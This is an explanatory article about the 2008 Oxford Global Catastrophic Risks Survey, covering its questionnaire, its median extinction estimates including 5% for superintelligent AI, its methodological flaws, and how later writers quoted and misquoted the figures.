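# The 2008 Global Catastrophic Risks Survey: what it asked, how it was quoted and how well it holds up

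## The conference, the questionnaire and the answers

The Global Catastrophic Risks Survey was an informal questionnaire about disasters that might kill very large numbers of people before 2100. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the University of Oxford circulated it in July 2008 among attendees of a conference on the subject. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) published the results in a five-page report, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. Two of the median estimates became well known, a 19% chance of human extinction from any cause before 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction by superintelligent AI.

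Both men worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre that Bostrom, a philosopher with a background in physics and computational neuroscience, founded in 2005. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history he wrote when the university closed the institute, Sandberg (2024) says that money was short in the early years. FHI then had three salaried researchers besides its director, and much of their work was on the ethics of human enhancement. Members already worried about AI, but it became a main research topic only after 2009, when the AI chapter of a book Bostrom was writing outgrew the rest. The 5% figure therefore predates FHI's specialisation in AI and comes from a meeting where AI was one of many topics.

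### Who was in the room

The conference ran from 17 to 20 July at Oxford's Saïd Business School. It opened on a Thursday evening with a lecture by Sir Crispin Tickell, who directed a policy programme at the university, and the launch of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book of essays that Bostrom had edited with the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković. One of the speakers, the bioethicist James Hughes, wrote afterwards that the two editors organised the meeting to bring together some of the book's authors (Hughes (2008), in *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford*). The book has 22 chapters on dangers including volcanic super-eruptions and totalitarian government. In his review, Seth Baum admired the book's breadth but regretted that it did not discuss expert elicitation, the practice of obtaining probabilities from informed people.

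The 21 talks in the *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) came from a similar spread of fields. Four were about space. David Morrison and William Napier spoke on asteroids and comets, Arnon Dar on supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, and Fred Adams on the far future of the universe. John Oxford spoke on the 1918 influenza pandemic and Ali Nouri on the misuse of biotechnology. Joseph Cirincione covered nuclear war, while William Potter and Gary Ackerman shared a lecture on nuclear terrorism. There were also talks on insurance, climate change, particle-physics experiments and the collapse of societies. Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix covered molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building products atom by atom. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke twice. His first talk was about how to think rationally about the end of the world, and only his second, on the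 Sunday, was mainly about AI.

Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the magazine Reason, attended at FHI's expense and wrote several reports. He summarized Yudkowsky's Sunday talk in one of them, *The End of Humanity*. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with access to its own source code could rapidly improve itself, and that people would get a single chance to make it friendly. If they failed, there would be no final battle and nowhere to hide. Bailey also reported that the speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism did not think either could wipe out humanity, whereas he thought self-improving AI and nanotechnology could. The survey's medians for extinction follow the same pattern. It is impossible to tell whether the lectures influenced the answers, because Sandberg and Bostrom did not record on which of the four days people filled in the form.

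Sandberg and Bostrom did not record who the respondents were, and they do not say how many people received the questionnaire or how many returned it. Bailey wrote in Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?* that the audience on the first evening was "small, and rather dapper". The speakers were mostly specialists in particular risks, but others could register too. The Oxford Martin School's *Conference* (2008) says the meeting gave delegates "an overview of the key risks", which suggests that some of them had come to learn. A "participant" could be a leading authority on asteroids with no particular knowledge of AI, or an interested listener.

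### What the questionnaire asked

Participants gave their "best guess" at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The form listed eight risks: molecular nanotech weapons, superintelligent AI, all wars, engineered pandemics, nuclear wars, nanotech accidents, natural pandemics and nuclear terrorism. For each risk, participants estimated the chance that it would kill at least one million people, kill at least one billion people, and cause human extinction. They also estimated the overall risk of extinction in a separate question, so a complete form held 25 probabilities.

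The survey counted deaths differently for different risks, which matters at the lower levels. It asked about the total killed for wars, nuclear wars, nuclear terrorism and AI, but about the number killed in the single biggest event for pandemics and nanotech accidents. Ten wars with 200,000 dead each would therefore pass the first threshold, while ten pandemics of that size would not. The categories also overlap, since wars include nuclear wars and might well involve nanotech weapons.

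On the AI question, respondents did not say how likely they thought it was that anyone would build a superintelligent AI before 2100. Someone who answered 5% may have thought such an AI was almost certain to be built and fairly safe, or unlikely to be built and very dangerous, and readers cannot tell which from the published answers.

All the questions cover the same period of about 91.5 years. Four days after the conference closed, Sandberg wrote in his blog post *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008) that the length of time makes an enormous difference to any probability. He gave the example of a giant meteor, which is a minuscule risk in one year but close to a certainty over a long enough period. Spread evenly, a 19% chance of extinction before 2100 comes to about 0.23% a year. People at the conference probably did not assume an even spread, though, since Sandberg described the leading dangers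 as improbable at present and likely to grow.

"Extinction" was also narrower than the conference's term, "global catastrophic risks", which FHI defined as those "that seriously threaten human well-being on a global scale" (Future of Humanity Institute). The institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* website said that 10,000 deaths would be too few to count as a global catastrophe and 10 million would be enough, but the institute saw no need to set an exact threshold. The questionnaire's lowest threshold, a million deaths, is between these two figures.

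The Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* biography of Bostrom notes that he introduced the concept of existential risk in a paper written in 2001. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A world dictatorship that never ended would qualify even if the population stayed in the billions. The survey's 19% figure doesn't include such outcomes. Anyone who thought them possible should therefore have put the chance of existential catastrophe higher than the chance of extinction.

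### The medians

A median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the median is 5%, while the average is a little over 17%. Medians are useful in a survey like this because a few extreme answers hardly change them. But they also hide disagreement, because the median would still be 5% if all five people had answered 5%.

These are the medians that Sandberg and Bostrom reported, with their advice to take them "with a grain of salt":

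| Risk before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI (total killed) | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars (total killed) | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars (total killed) | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Single biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
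| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism (total killed) | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction from any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

AI and nanotech weapons tied for the highest extinction estimate, at 5% each, with war just behind. Nanotech weapons also had much higher estimates than AI for the lesser disasters. Still, AI's 5% is more than a quarter of the overall 19%, a large share for a danger that was the main subject of one of the 21 lectures.

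For AI, the median probability was 5% both for an event that kills a billion people and for one that kills everyone. The second can't be more likely than the first, since an event that kills everyone also kills a billion people, and in most rows its median is much lower. For a natural pandemic, the median fell from 5% to 0.05%. The most likely explanation for the AI figures is that many respondents thought an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone, much as Yudkowsky argued in his talk. This is uncertain because each median comes from its own set of answers, and the middle respondent in one column may not be the middle respondent in the next.

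Respondents attributed almost none of the extinction risk to nature, giving the one natural danger on the form 0.05%. This fits what Bostrom had told the opening audience, that the biggest existential risks all originate with human beings. In a talk at the conference, Sandberg, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Toby Ord argued that when an expert calculates a tiny probability, the chance that the calculation rests on a mistake can be far larger than the result. The survey's respondents were guessing rather than calculating, and it is hard to believe that anyone can tell 0.03% from 0.05% by feel. It is safer to conclude only that they thought the two dangers given these figures were very unlikely to cause extinction.

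The eight extinction medians add up to 17.58%, close to the overall figure of 19%, and causes that the form did not name could account for the difference. This is only weak evidence that the respondents were consistent, because a group's medians do not have to add up the way one person's probabilities should. Some of the categories also overlap, so the sum may count the same deaths twice.

Sandberg and Bostrom plotted the individual answers in an appendix as grey dots, shifted slightly so that readers could tell them apart, with a bar at each median. Nothing else in the report shows how much the respondents disagreed or how many answered each question.

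The date of the report is also uncertain. Its cover gives only the year, and the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* reports page lists it as FHI's first research report. The university archive's record for *Global catastrophic risks survey* (2008) gives a publication date of 1 January 2008. That is more than six months before the conference, so it is presumably a default entry for the year.

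### What respondents added

Respondents could add risks that the eight rows left out. Several added a totalitarian world government, disasters caused by climate change, and shortages of resources or ecological breakdown. Several also named "other risks", some specific and some unknowable in advance. Further suggestions included asteroid and comet impacts, electromagnetic pulses, genocide, physics experiments, contamination brought back by space probes, high-tech attacks on societies that depend on fragile computer systems, and bad crisis management. The report gives no probabilities for any of these, even climate change and asteroids, which both had speakers at the conference.

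Sandberg's blog post gives some idea of how people at the conference regarded the missing items. He wrote that astronomical threats seemed to be receding and that nobody took physics disasters seriously. Climate change seemed to him far milder than most of the disasters discussed, though it could make other risks worse. But he listed "other bangs", meaning extinction events that no one has yet thought of, among the meeting's top concerns, along with bioweapons, nanoweapons and superintelligence. He argued for including them on the grounds that we see no sign of alien civilisations. If disasters explain that absence, they must be very large, and hard to predict even for a civilisation that suspects they are coming. A respondent who agreed could express this in numbers only by answering the overall question.

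Respondents also wrote recommendations for policymakers, and those on nuclear weapons were the most concrete. Several wanted disarmament, or at least arsenals too small to cause an existential catastrophe, along with smaller stocks of highly enriched uranium and weapons that are harder to launch by accident. The lectures had covered these themes too. Potter warned of the 1,700 tonnes of enriched uranium in the world, and Cirincione of the thousands of warheads ready for launch within about 15 minutes.

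On biotechnology, one proposal was for global governance with powers of enforcement, and another was for an international body to study catastrophic risks as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change studies the climate. Early detection and defences against misuse attracted much interest. Others suggested refuges, more research on cyber security, or preparation for whole categories of disaster instead of individual types. A workshop for policymakers on 21 July, which many of the conference participants attended, produced similar ideas. Tickell's (2008) *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* lists recommendations that the British government do more against the spread of enriched uranium and promote an international process for assessing biological risks. The workshop also urged governments to estimate catastrophic risks with structured techniques more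 elaborate than the previous days' questionnaire, such as prediction markets and the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds.

Respondents disagreed about whether to fund AI, nanotechnology and the enhancement of human thinking. Some would have avoided funding them at all, while others wanted crash programmes so that the right people would develop them first, understand the dangers, and be able to use the technologies against the other risks on the list.

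## Weaknesses of the sample and the method

Sandberg and Bostrom warned in three sentences directly under their table of medians that they had left out blank answers and that cognitive biases had probably affected the rest. They did not discuss what kind of people attend such a conference, how much those people had influenced one another, or how the questions overlapped. Critics later raised several of these points. Some of the faults probably made the figures too high, but it is hard to tell whether others raised or lowered them.

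### Self-selection

The survey sampled only people at a conference on global catastrophic risks, and people who think such a catastrophe very unlikely seldom attend one. In a 2010 post on the discussion site LessWrong called *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, a user asked what data lay behind the estimates of the danger from AI made by the Singularity Institute (SIAI), Yudkowsky's employer. One commenter offered the survey as evidence. Another objected that high estimates were to be expected from people who had thought these risks important enough to go to a conference about them.

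This selection effect can be large. If one person in a hundred thinks extinction this century is likely, and those people are a hundred times as likely as everyone else to attend, they would make up about half of the attendees. With that many extreme answers, even the median would be skewed.

One reply was that most attendees specialised in asteroids, nuclear weapons, disease and other subjects rather than AI, yet still gave AI more than a quarter of the total risk. Another was that they may have known more than the public, which tends to dismiss such dangers without thinking about them. If estimates rise as people learn the facts, well-informed respondents will give high estimates for a good reason.

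The first reply is stronger for the AI figure than for the overall figure, since an astronomer who came because of comets was selected for an interest in catastrophe but not for views on AI. Some specialists, such as the speakers on nuclear weapons, also played down their own subjects as threats to human survival, which supports the reply. However, the lecturers on AI and nanotechnology came from organisations devoted to making those technologies safe. Bailey, in Reason, called Yudkowsky's main recommendation, more mathematical research on friendly AI, "somewhat self-serving".

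The report does not break the answers down by field, so the survey can't show whether knowledge or prior belief explains the high estimates. Self-selection probably raised the 19% estimate, but its effect on the 5% estimate is less certain.

### Answers given at a conference

Pooling many guesses can give a better answer than a single guess, but only if people's mistakes differ. Rowe and Beard (2018) explain this with the Condorcet jury theorem in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*. Suppose that each of 25 people has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and that they judge independently. The majority will be right about 85% of the time. But if all 25 repeat what a lecturer told them, the group will be right only as often as the lecturer is. Numerical guesses have the same problem, since a median cancels errors that point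 in different directions but keeps any error that everyone shares.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) discuss the 2008 survey in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* and point out that it is hard to guarantee independent answers in a survey taken at a conference. They suggest an anonymous online form as a partial remedy. It could only be partial because many of the research communities involved are so close-knit that their members will have influenced one another long before any conference.

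The lectures are one possible shared influence, since the medians resemble the speakers' own views on which dangers could end humanity. In Bailey's account of the nanotechnology lecture, Treder and Phoenix described desktop factories that could make almost any product, including weapons far more powerful than today's, and argued that such weapons would give their owners a strong incentive to strike first. Phoenix expected the technology within a couple of decades. A listener who filled in the form an hour later might well have given a higher estimate for nanotech weapons than they would have the day before.

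The timing of the answers is unknown, so this is only a possibility. Still, readers can't assume that the respondents answered independently.

### Blank answers

Sandberg and Bostrom dropped non-responses from their calculations, although they acknowledged that some blanks might have meant a probability of zero. In an invented example, 20 people return the form and 14 of them answer the question about extinction by AI, giving 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 50%. The median is 5%. If all six blanks meant zero, the median falls to 2.5%, half the published figure. If three meant zero and the other three meant no opinion, the median of the 17 answers is still 5%.

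Adding zeros can never raise a median, so if this fault had any effect, it made the figures too high. The size of the effect depends on how many blanks each row had, which the report does not give. With 25 probabilities to fill in, people were also likely to skip some, and different people may have skipped different rows, so the medians for AI and for engineered pandemics may come from different groups.

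There is some evidence that experts who refuse to give a number can mean "impossible". Beard and colleagues describe unpublished work from 2018 in which David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people. At first they tended to say this could never happen. Manheim asked them for a fundamental reason why it couldn't, and then had them work out what such a disease would have to be like. After that, all but one stopped calling it utterly impossible, and he got useful answers that agreed reasonably well. A paper form doesn't allow this kind of questioning. Manheim's experience also lends some support to the reply on LessWrong that people's estimates rise once they look at the subject closely.

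### Unpacking, availability and concern

Unpacking bias is the tendency to give an event a higher total probability when its possible causes are listed separately. Each named cause reminds people of a way the event could happen, and each line on a form seems to need a number above zero. Someone who writes 1% in eight rows to mean "practically never" ends up with a total of nearly 8%. Some respondents evidently did use much smaller numbers, since the medians for natural pandemics and nuclear terrorism are well below 0.1%.

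The survey's figures are not enough to tell whether unpacking inflated the eight rows, because the same people answered the specific and overall questions on the same form. The rows add up to slightly less than the 19% that people gave for extinction from any cause, when inflation should have pushed the sum above it, but the list of dangers could have inflated the 19% as well. A proper test would ask a second group only the overall question.

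The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Four days of talks about catastrophe would have supplied many examples. This probably raised the estimates for dangers that speakers described in detail, and it may have lowered them for dangers that nobody mentioned. Sandberg and Bostrom also listed "old-fashioned optimism and pessimism", which could raise or lower the estimates.

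Sandberg put it more bluntly in a blog post of 24 July 2008, *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, where he wrote that merely having people estimate likelihoods "is to invite cognitive biases, politics and mixing up probability with concern". Someone who mixes up probability with concern may, for example, write 5% for AI risk because they believe the world neglects it, without having thought about whether 1% or 10% would be more accurate. On politics, Sandberg reported a theory that Steve Rayner had presented at the conference, which links egalitarian values to a belief in looming catastrophe and competitive, market-minded values to the opposite belief.

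Experts sometimes choose their estimates for effect. Rowe and Beard report that Martin Hellman deliberately understated the probability of nuclear war so that more people would take his estimate seriously. They also report that Nicholas Stern, in a review of the economics of climate change, chose his figure for human extinction to justify the highest discount rate he thought defensible. Respondents at Oxford had less reason to do this in an informal survey, but they might have done something similar without noticing.

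### Overlapping and missing questions

The sum of the eight extinction medians, 17.58%, counts nuclear wars twice. It also counts as two extinctions any future in which two of the dangers would each have been fatal. Leaving out the nuclear-war row and treating the other seven risks as independent, one multiplies the chances of surviving each of them and subtracts the result from 1:

1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997) ≈ 15.6%

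If the listed risks were independent, their combined probability would be 15.6%. To reach the 19% that respondents gave separately for the overall risk, causes missing from the form would have to contribute about 4%, as much as all wars. That is not absurd, since the form had no row for climate change, totalitarian government or unknown dangers. But the risks are not really independent, because a great war might be fought with engineered diseases or nanotech weapons. If the dangers tend to occur together, the combined figure is lower than 15.6% and the gap is wider.

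But these sums are unreliable, because the medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total. Suppose three people each see a 10% chance of extinction, and one attributes it all to AI, one to nanotechnology and one to disease. Two of the three answers for each cause are zero, so every median is 0%, and so is their sum. If each person instead splits the 10% equally between two of the causes, and each leaves out a different one, every cause receives 5%, 5% and 0%. The medians then add up to 15%, although each person's total is still 10%. The survey's medians for separate causes could therefore add up to less or more than 19% even if every respondent was consistent.

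The same difficulty applies to a question the survey left out, whether anyone would build a superintelligent AI by 2100. Beard and colleagues note that even if the survey had asked this separately, readers could not have multiplied the medians. In another invented example, three people put the chance that superintelligence is built at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance that it then kills everyone at 90%, 50% and 1%. Both medians are 50%, and their product is 25%. But each person's own two numbers multiply to 9%, 25% and 0.9%, with a median of 9%. Sandberg and Bostrom would have needed to ask everyone both questions and multiply each person's answers before taking the median.

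Dividing each extinction median by the median for a billion deaths roughly indicates how likely respondents thought a disaster of that size was to cause extinction. The extinction figure is one hundredth of the billion-death figure for natural pandemics, a tenth for nuclear wars, a fifth for engineered pandemics and a half for nanotech weapons. For AI the two are equal. Respondents may have expected an AI disaster on that scale to leave no survivors, but the same answers could come from scope neglect, a bias in which people respond to the type of disaster and pay little attention to its size. Someone with a vague sense that AI is "about 5% dangerous" would write 5% in both columns. The appendix plots individual answers as dots but doesn't link each person's answers across columns, so it can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

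The survey asked for total deaths in some rows and for the single biggest event in others. This inconsistency does little harm to the extinction figures, because one event is enough to cause extinction.

### How researchers have rated such estimates

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, thought the survey's estimates were probably "highly subjective and unreliable" because the survey did not account for response bias and nobody had calibrated the respondents beforehand. A person is well calibrated if things they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Beard and colleagues say that a few hours of training with free tools can teach most people to judge their own uncertainty reliably, though that doesn't give anyone knowledge of unprecedented events.

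Millett and Snyder-Beattie also made estimates from historical data, which show how much the result depends on the method. The highest, for terrorist attacks with biological weapons, was 0.00014% a year, or roughly 0.013% over the survey's period of about 91.5 years. The survey's median for engineered pandemics was 2%, about 150 times as high. This doesn't necessarily mean the survey is wrong, because the historical models leave out future advances in biotechnology, the main reason for worrying about engineered pandemics, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie called them conservative. But such a large difference makes it hard to regard the 2% as a measurement.

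Other estimates of extinction risk had the same problem. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, judged that none of the high estimates by researchers and commissions used a rigorous and suitable method. They compared seven methods, from simply asking people to computer models of many possible worlds, and recommended combining them.

Beard and colleagues, whose article reappeared as a book chapter in 2024, disagreed with that recommendation, because showing one panel the results of every method might make different perspectives too alike. They preferred to choose a method for the purpose at hand, and rated ten of them on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence. Uncertainty is how well it measures doubt and corrects for bias. Accessibility is how easily a small research group can apply it, and utility is how credible and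 helpful the results are for policy. These are their ratings for surveys like the one at Oxford and for three alternatives:

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
| Survey of opinions, simply averaged | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured questioning, such as Delphi | High/Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
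| Prediction market | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

They were less sure of the accessibility ratings for surveys and prediction markets, and of the uncertainty and utility ratings for structured questioning. The ratings apply to each method in general, and the 2008 survey would presumably do worse on rigour than the typical survey, since its report doesn't give the number of respondents. In their earlier working paper, Rowe and Beard had rated simple surveys "High" for ease of communicating and using the results. Surveys were rated "Low" on the later criterion of utility, which is broader and includes credibility.

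Better techniques were known in Oxford at the time. The workshop on 21 July recommended the Delphi method, prediction markets, peer review and exercises in which opposing teams test each other's assumptions. According to Tickell, it also told governments to watch for institutional agendas and cognitive biases. Between the rounds of a Delphi study, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and the reasons for them, and asks people with extreme answers to defend theirs. This would have shown why respondents chose 5% for AI. It wouldn't have corrected a badly chosen panel, and people may move towards the group just to agree with it. Prediction markets, where traders bet on outcomes, have a more basic problem with extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings. Beard and colleagues suggest markets on lesser events instead, such as an asteroid passing within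 the Moon's orbit.

Baum replied that the best methods for quantifying existential risk are also the hardest to carry out, and that decision-makers only sometimes need a probability, so a costly analysis is not always worthwhile. On this view, a quick questionnaire could be a reasonable choice for a small institute with little money, as long as nobody treats it as more than that. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted the trade-off between rigour and ease but answered that researchers in the field could easily improve on both. The 2008 survey supports their answer. With the same budget, its organisers could have asked respondents for their field, told them to write 0 if they meant zero, and printed the number of answers beside each median.

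## How later writers used the figures

Most writers who reused the survey copied its numbers correctly. However, the descriptions of who had answered and what the numbers measured changed, and writers often left out the warnings under the table. By 2010 a commenter on LessWrong was citing the survey as evidence about AI. Over the next decade the figures appeared in a policy journal, on a news site, on Wikipedia and in a spreadsheet of forecasts.

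### Bostrom's footnote

Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that reducing existential risk should be the dominant aim of anyone acting out of concern for humankind as a whole. He wrote that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century were "fairly typical among those who have examined the issue". He added that such estimates depend heavily on subjective judgment and that the most reasonable figure might be much higher or lower.

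A footnote to that sentence gives two figures. One is the survey's 19%, from what Bostrom calls an informal poll "among mainly academic experts on various global catastrophic risks". The other is from Stern's review of the economics of climate change, which used an extinction probability of 0.1% a year, or 9.5% over a century. Rounded, these are the two ends of Bostrom's range, though he does not say he derived it from them. If they are its main support, the range rests on a conference questionnaire and an assumption Stern made to choose a discount rate. Both figures also refer to extinction, whereas the range is for existential catastrophe, a broader category that should be at least as likely.

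The 2008 report had called the respondents only "participants". Bostrom helped to organise the conference and may have known most of the people there, so the description "mainly academic experts" could well be accurate, but readers can't check it. His footnote also warns that the respondents' views may not represent those of the wider expert community, a useful caveat that the 2008 report lacked. However, he left out the report's caveats about blank answers and cognitive biases.

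Bostrom's main argument hardly depends on the 19% figure. He estimated that the Earth alone could support at least 10^16 future human lives. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives (10^16 × 10^-8). The result depends on how far people can reduce the risk, and it would be the same if the starting risk were 2% instead of 19%. In the article, the survey only helped to show that people who had studied the subject did not regard the danger as negligible.

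The Future of Humanity Institute gave less context on its website for general readers. The reading list on *existential risk* describes the survey as an "informal expert poll" with a median of 19%, and adds no warning. Yet the same list corrects a common misreading of the astronomer Martin Rees's "fifty-fifty" odds on the survival of our present civilisation, pointing out that the end of that civilisation would not necessarily mean human extinction. The site's *Frequently Asked Questions* repeats the 10–20% range and says that nobody can quantify the total risk rigorously. It gives no source for the range and does not mention that part of it came from a questionnaire.

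### The 2016 report and the car-crash comparison

The survey next appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a policy report for the Global Challenges Foundation. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) wanted to persuade readers that global catastrophic risks need attention and to suggest who should act on them. According to *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they cited both the survey and Stern but said that a reasonable estimate is hard to make. Andrew Snyder-Beattie of FHI, who co-wrote the report, criticised the survey's figures in his 2017 article with Millett.

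News coverage used Stern's number rather than the survey's. The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman described what happened in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016). Stern had assumed a 0.1% annual chance of extinction for a model. The 2016 report said that his review "suggested" this figure, and a full-page quotation in the report then called it an "estimate" and concluded that an extinction event was over five times likelier than a car crash to kill a typical person. Robinson Meyer based an article in The Atlantic on the comparison. After a critic on Tumblr traced the number back to Stern, the Global Priorities Project, where most of the report's authors worked, published a correction, and The Atlantic changed its text.

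The survey's 19% was an estimate from the start, so nobody could make the same mistake with it. But using it would have made the comparison with car crashes even more startling. Meyer put the annual chance of dying in a crash at one in 9,395. If the survey's risk is spread evenly, it comes to about 0.23% a year, which would make a person more than 20 times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash in any given year. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison makes a set of guesses look as reliable as a count of road deaths.

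The bioethics news site BioEdge may have repeated a figure based on the survey. *The end is nigh!*, its article on the 2016 report, gives the annual risk of extinction as 0.1%, "and perhaps as much as 0.2%". The lower figure is Stern's. The higher one is close to the survey's annual rate, but this could be a coincidence.

### "5 to 19 percent"

In July 2018 the science communicator Liv Boeree wrote in Vox of a "5 to 19 percent chance of complete human extinction" by the end of the century. *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* quotes her, notes that she referred to the FHI survey, and asks where the 5% came from. It may be the survey's median for AI or for nanotech weapons. If so, the range runs from the risk from a single cause to the risk from all causes together. Nothing in the survey supports the natural reading of the range, that cautious experts say 5% and worried ones say 19%.

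The forum user had been telling people that the chance of extinction was "~10% or 5-19%", usually adding that it would be good to get it below 1%. The post lists the survey as a source and gives 19% as the chance by 2100 from its various risks "taken together". The 19% is the median answer to a separate question, which Sandberg and Bostrom plotted on its own, but the post's wording makes it sound like a sum.

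The 19% figure comes from respondents' overall answers, which could already have included climate change, totalitarian government and dangers nobody has thought of. Adding something for these could therefore count them twice, though it would be reasonable if 19% were the sum of the eight named dangers. Simon Beard, one of the researchers who later reviewed methods for estimating existential risk, raised a similar problem in a comment on the post. A pandemic might cause a state with nuclear weapons to collapse, and the weapons might then fall into the wrong hands. People who pool separate estimates for each threat can easily count such a disaster twice or not at all.

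Beard also wrote that even when researchers publish honest ranges, commentators soon drop them, "preferring to focus on one simple figure". Writing the review left him feeling that it is sometimes best not to put such numbers on risks at all, although he kept working with these estimates and hoped to improve them.

Gregory Lewis, who worked at FHI, thought the overall risk figure might have surprisingly little effect on what people should do. In his view, the case for reducing existential risk is much the same whether the risk is 10% or 0.001%, because it depends on how easily people can reduce the risk and how they value future generations. He thought it more useful to know how the risk from AI compares with the risk from nuclear war, which people can judge without an absolute number for either. On this view, the survey's ranking of dangers would be more useful than its overall estimate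 of 19%.

Another commenter replied that differences within Lewis's range matter a great deal. At the high end, work on extinction would be an effective way to save people already alive, so its value would depend less on concern for future generations. In a population of eight billion, cutting a 19% risk by a tenth would save about 150 million people on average, while the same proportional cut to a 0.001% risk would save 8,000. This reply seems right for anyone who gives substantial weight to people living now. Lewis's point is stronger for those who, like Bostrom in 2013, count all the lives that could ever exist.

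One commenter on the estimates, who had been an effective altruist for four years, was "thoroughly shocked by these numbers" and concluded that the whole movement should work only on existential risk. Someone replied that donors need to know how likely their money is to prevent a danger, as well as how large the danger is.

### Wikipedia's table

Wikipedia's editors kept more of the warnings than many other writers did. A copy of the article *Global catastrophic risk*, made in 2016 or later, reproduces all nine extinction medians. It repeats the advice to take them "with a grain of salt", and says that the estimates leave out risks such as climate change and probably reflect the cognitive biases of the conference participants. It also keeps the original word for the people surveyed, "participants".

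The editors moved the 19% from the bottom row of the original table to the top row of theirs and omitted the columns for a million and a billion deaths, so readers can't see how the dangers compared at those lower death tolls. The article then presents the car-crash comparison from the 2016 report as an estimate.

### Aird's database and the annual rate

In April 2020 Michael Aird, who was working with the research group Convergence Analysis, published a spreadsheet of existential risk estimates and invited others to suggest additions. Aird (2020) attributes the 19% to "GCR Conference", which avoids calling the respondents experts but makes the conference sound like a single forecaster. He notes that the figure is a median and that the original report shows the individual answers. He left out Stern's 0.1% because Stern had not meant it as an estimate.

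A stored copy of the spreadsheet converts the estimates to a common period. If the annual risk *r* is constant, the chance of surviving 92 years is (1 − *r*)^92. Setting this equal to 81%, the survey's implied chance of survival, gives:

*r* = 1 − 0.81^(1/92) ≈ 0.23% a year

The risk over a full century is then:

1 − 0.81^(100/92) ≈ 20.5%

Dividing 19% by 92 would give a slightly lower annual rate, 0.21%, because division does not account for humanity facing each year's risk only if it has survived the years before.

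The conversion lets readers compare estimates for different periods, but it assumes a constant risk, which the respondents probably did not. The assumption becomes unrealistic over longer periods. A commenter on the 2018 forum post calculated that Stern's constant 0.1% a year would leave civilisation less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting another 10,000 years. At the survey's rate, the chance would be about one in nine billion. The respondents at Oxford were not asked about the next 10,000 years, and they could have believed that humanity would be fairly safe if it got through this century.

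The stored copy also has a column headed "Subjective Quality Weighting", which gives the survey a weight of 10, users of the forecasting site Metaculus 3, and most individual authors 1. It is unclear whether Aird added the column, which includes no reasons for the weights. Whoever chose them may have thought that a group's answer deserved more weight than one person's. That is sensible in general, but less so for a group of unknown size whose answers may not have been independent.

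The averages at the bottom of the list do not use these weights. Eight of the estimates have a figure per century, and their plain average is 18.2%, with a median of 17.6%. Applying the weights would lower the average to about 17.5% but raise the median to 20.5%, which is the survey's own figure. The survey would have 10 of the 19 units of weight, and an estimate with more than half the weight is always the weighted median, whatever the other estimates are. The list also mixes extinction, existential catastrophe and the end of present civilisation, and Aird warned that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers.

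Aird quotes the appendix by Beard and colleagues as saying that the survey gave no time frame for its predictions about individual risks. He thought this was wrong but was not certain. Without a time frame, the 5% for AI could refer to any period, and nobody could convert it to an annual rate. The survey report supports Aird, since its opening paragraph says that participants estimated the chance of disasters "before 2100". The mistake is understandable, because the table gives the year only in the row for overall extinction.

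The AI figure then moved from the spreadsheet to Metaforecast, a website that collects forecasts from many sources. A stored version of its data, *Daily commit*, attributes the 5% to "Global Catastrophic Risk Conference (~2008)" and repeats Aird's note about the time frame. The format reduces each estimate to probabilities of "yes" and "no". Another version, *xrisk questions*, records a published range of 0–10% for an AI catastrophe as 5% "yes" and 95% "no", which makes the midpoint of a range look the same as a survey median.

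### Why the number spread

The survey's format probably encouraged writers to quote it. It gave one figure for each cause of extinction, in a table that takes a minute to read, and Beard's remark about simple figures suggests why writers would prefer that to a range. The report also looked more formal than the questionnaire behind it, with an Oxford institute's name on the cover, a technical report number and a suggested citation. A writer in a hurry could easily have mistaken it for a full study. Bostrom himself used the figure in an article that set out the case for the whole field, which would have brought it to many readers who never opened the original.

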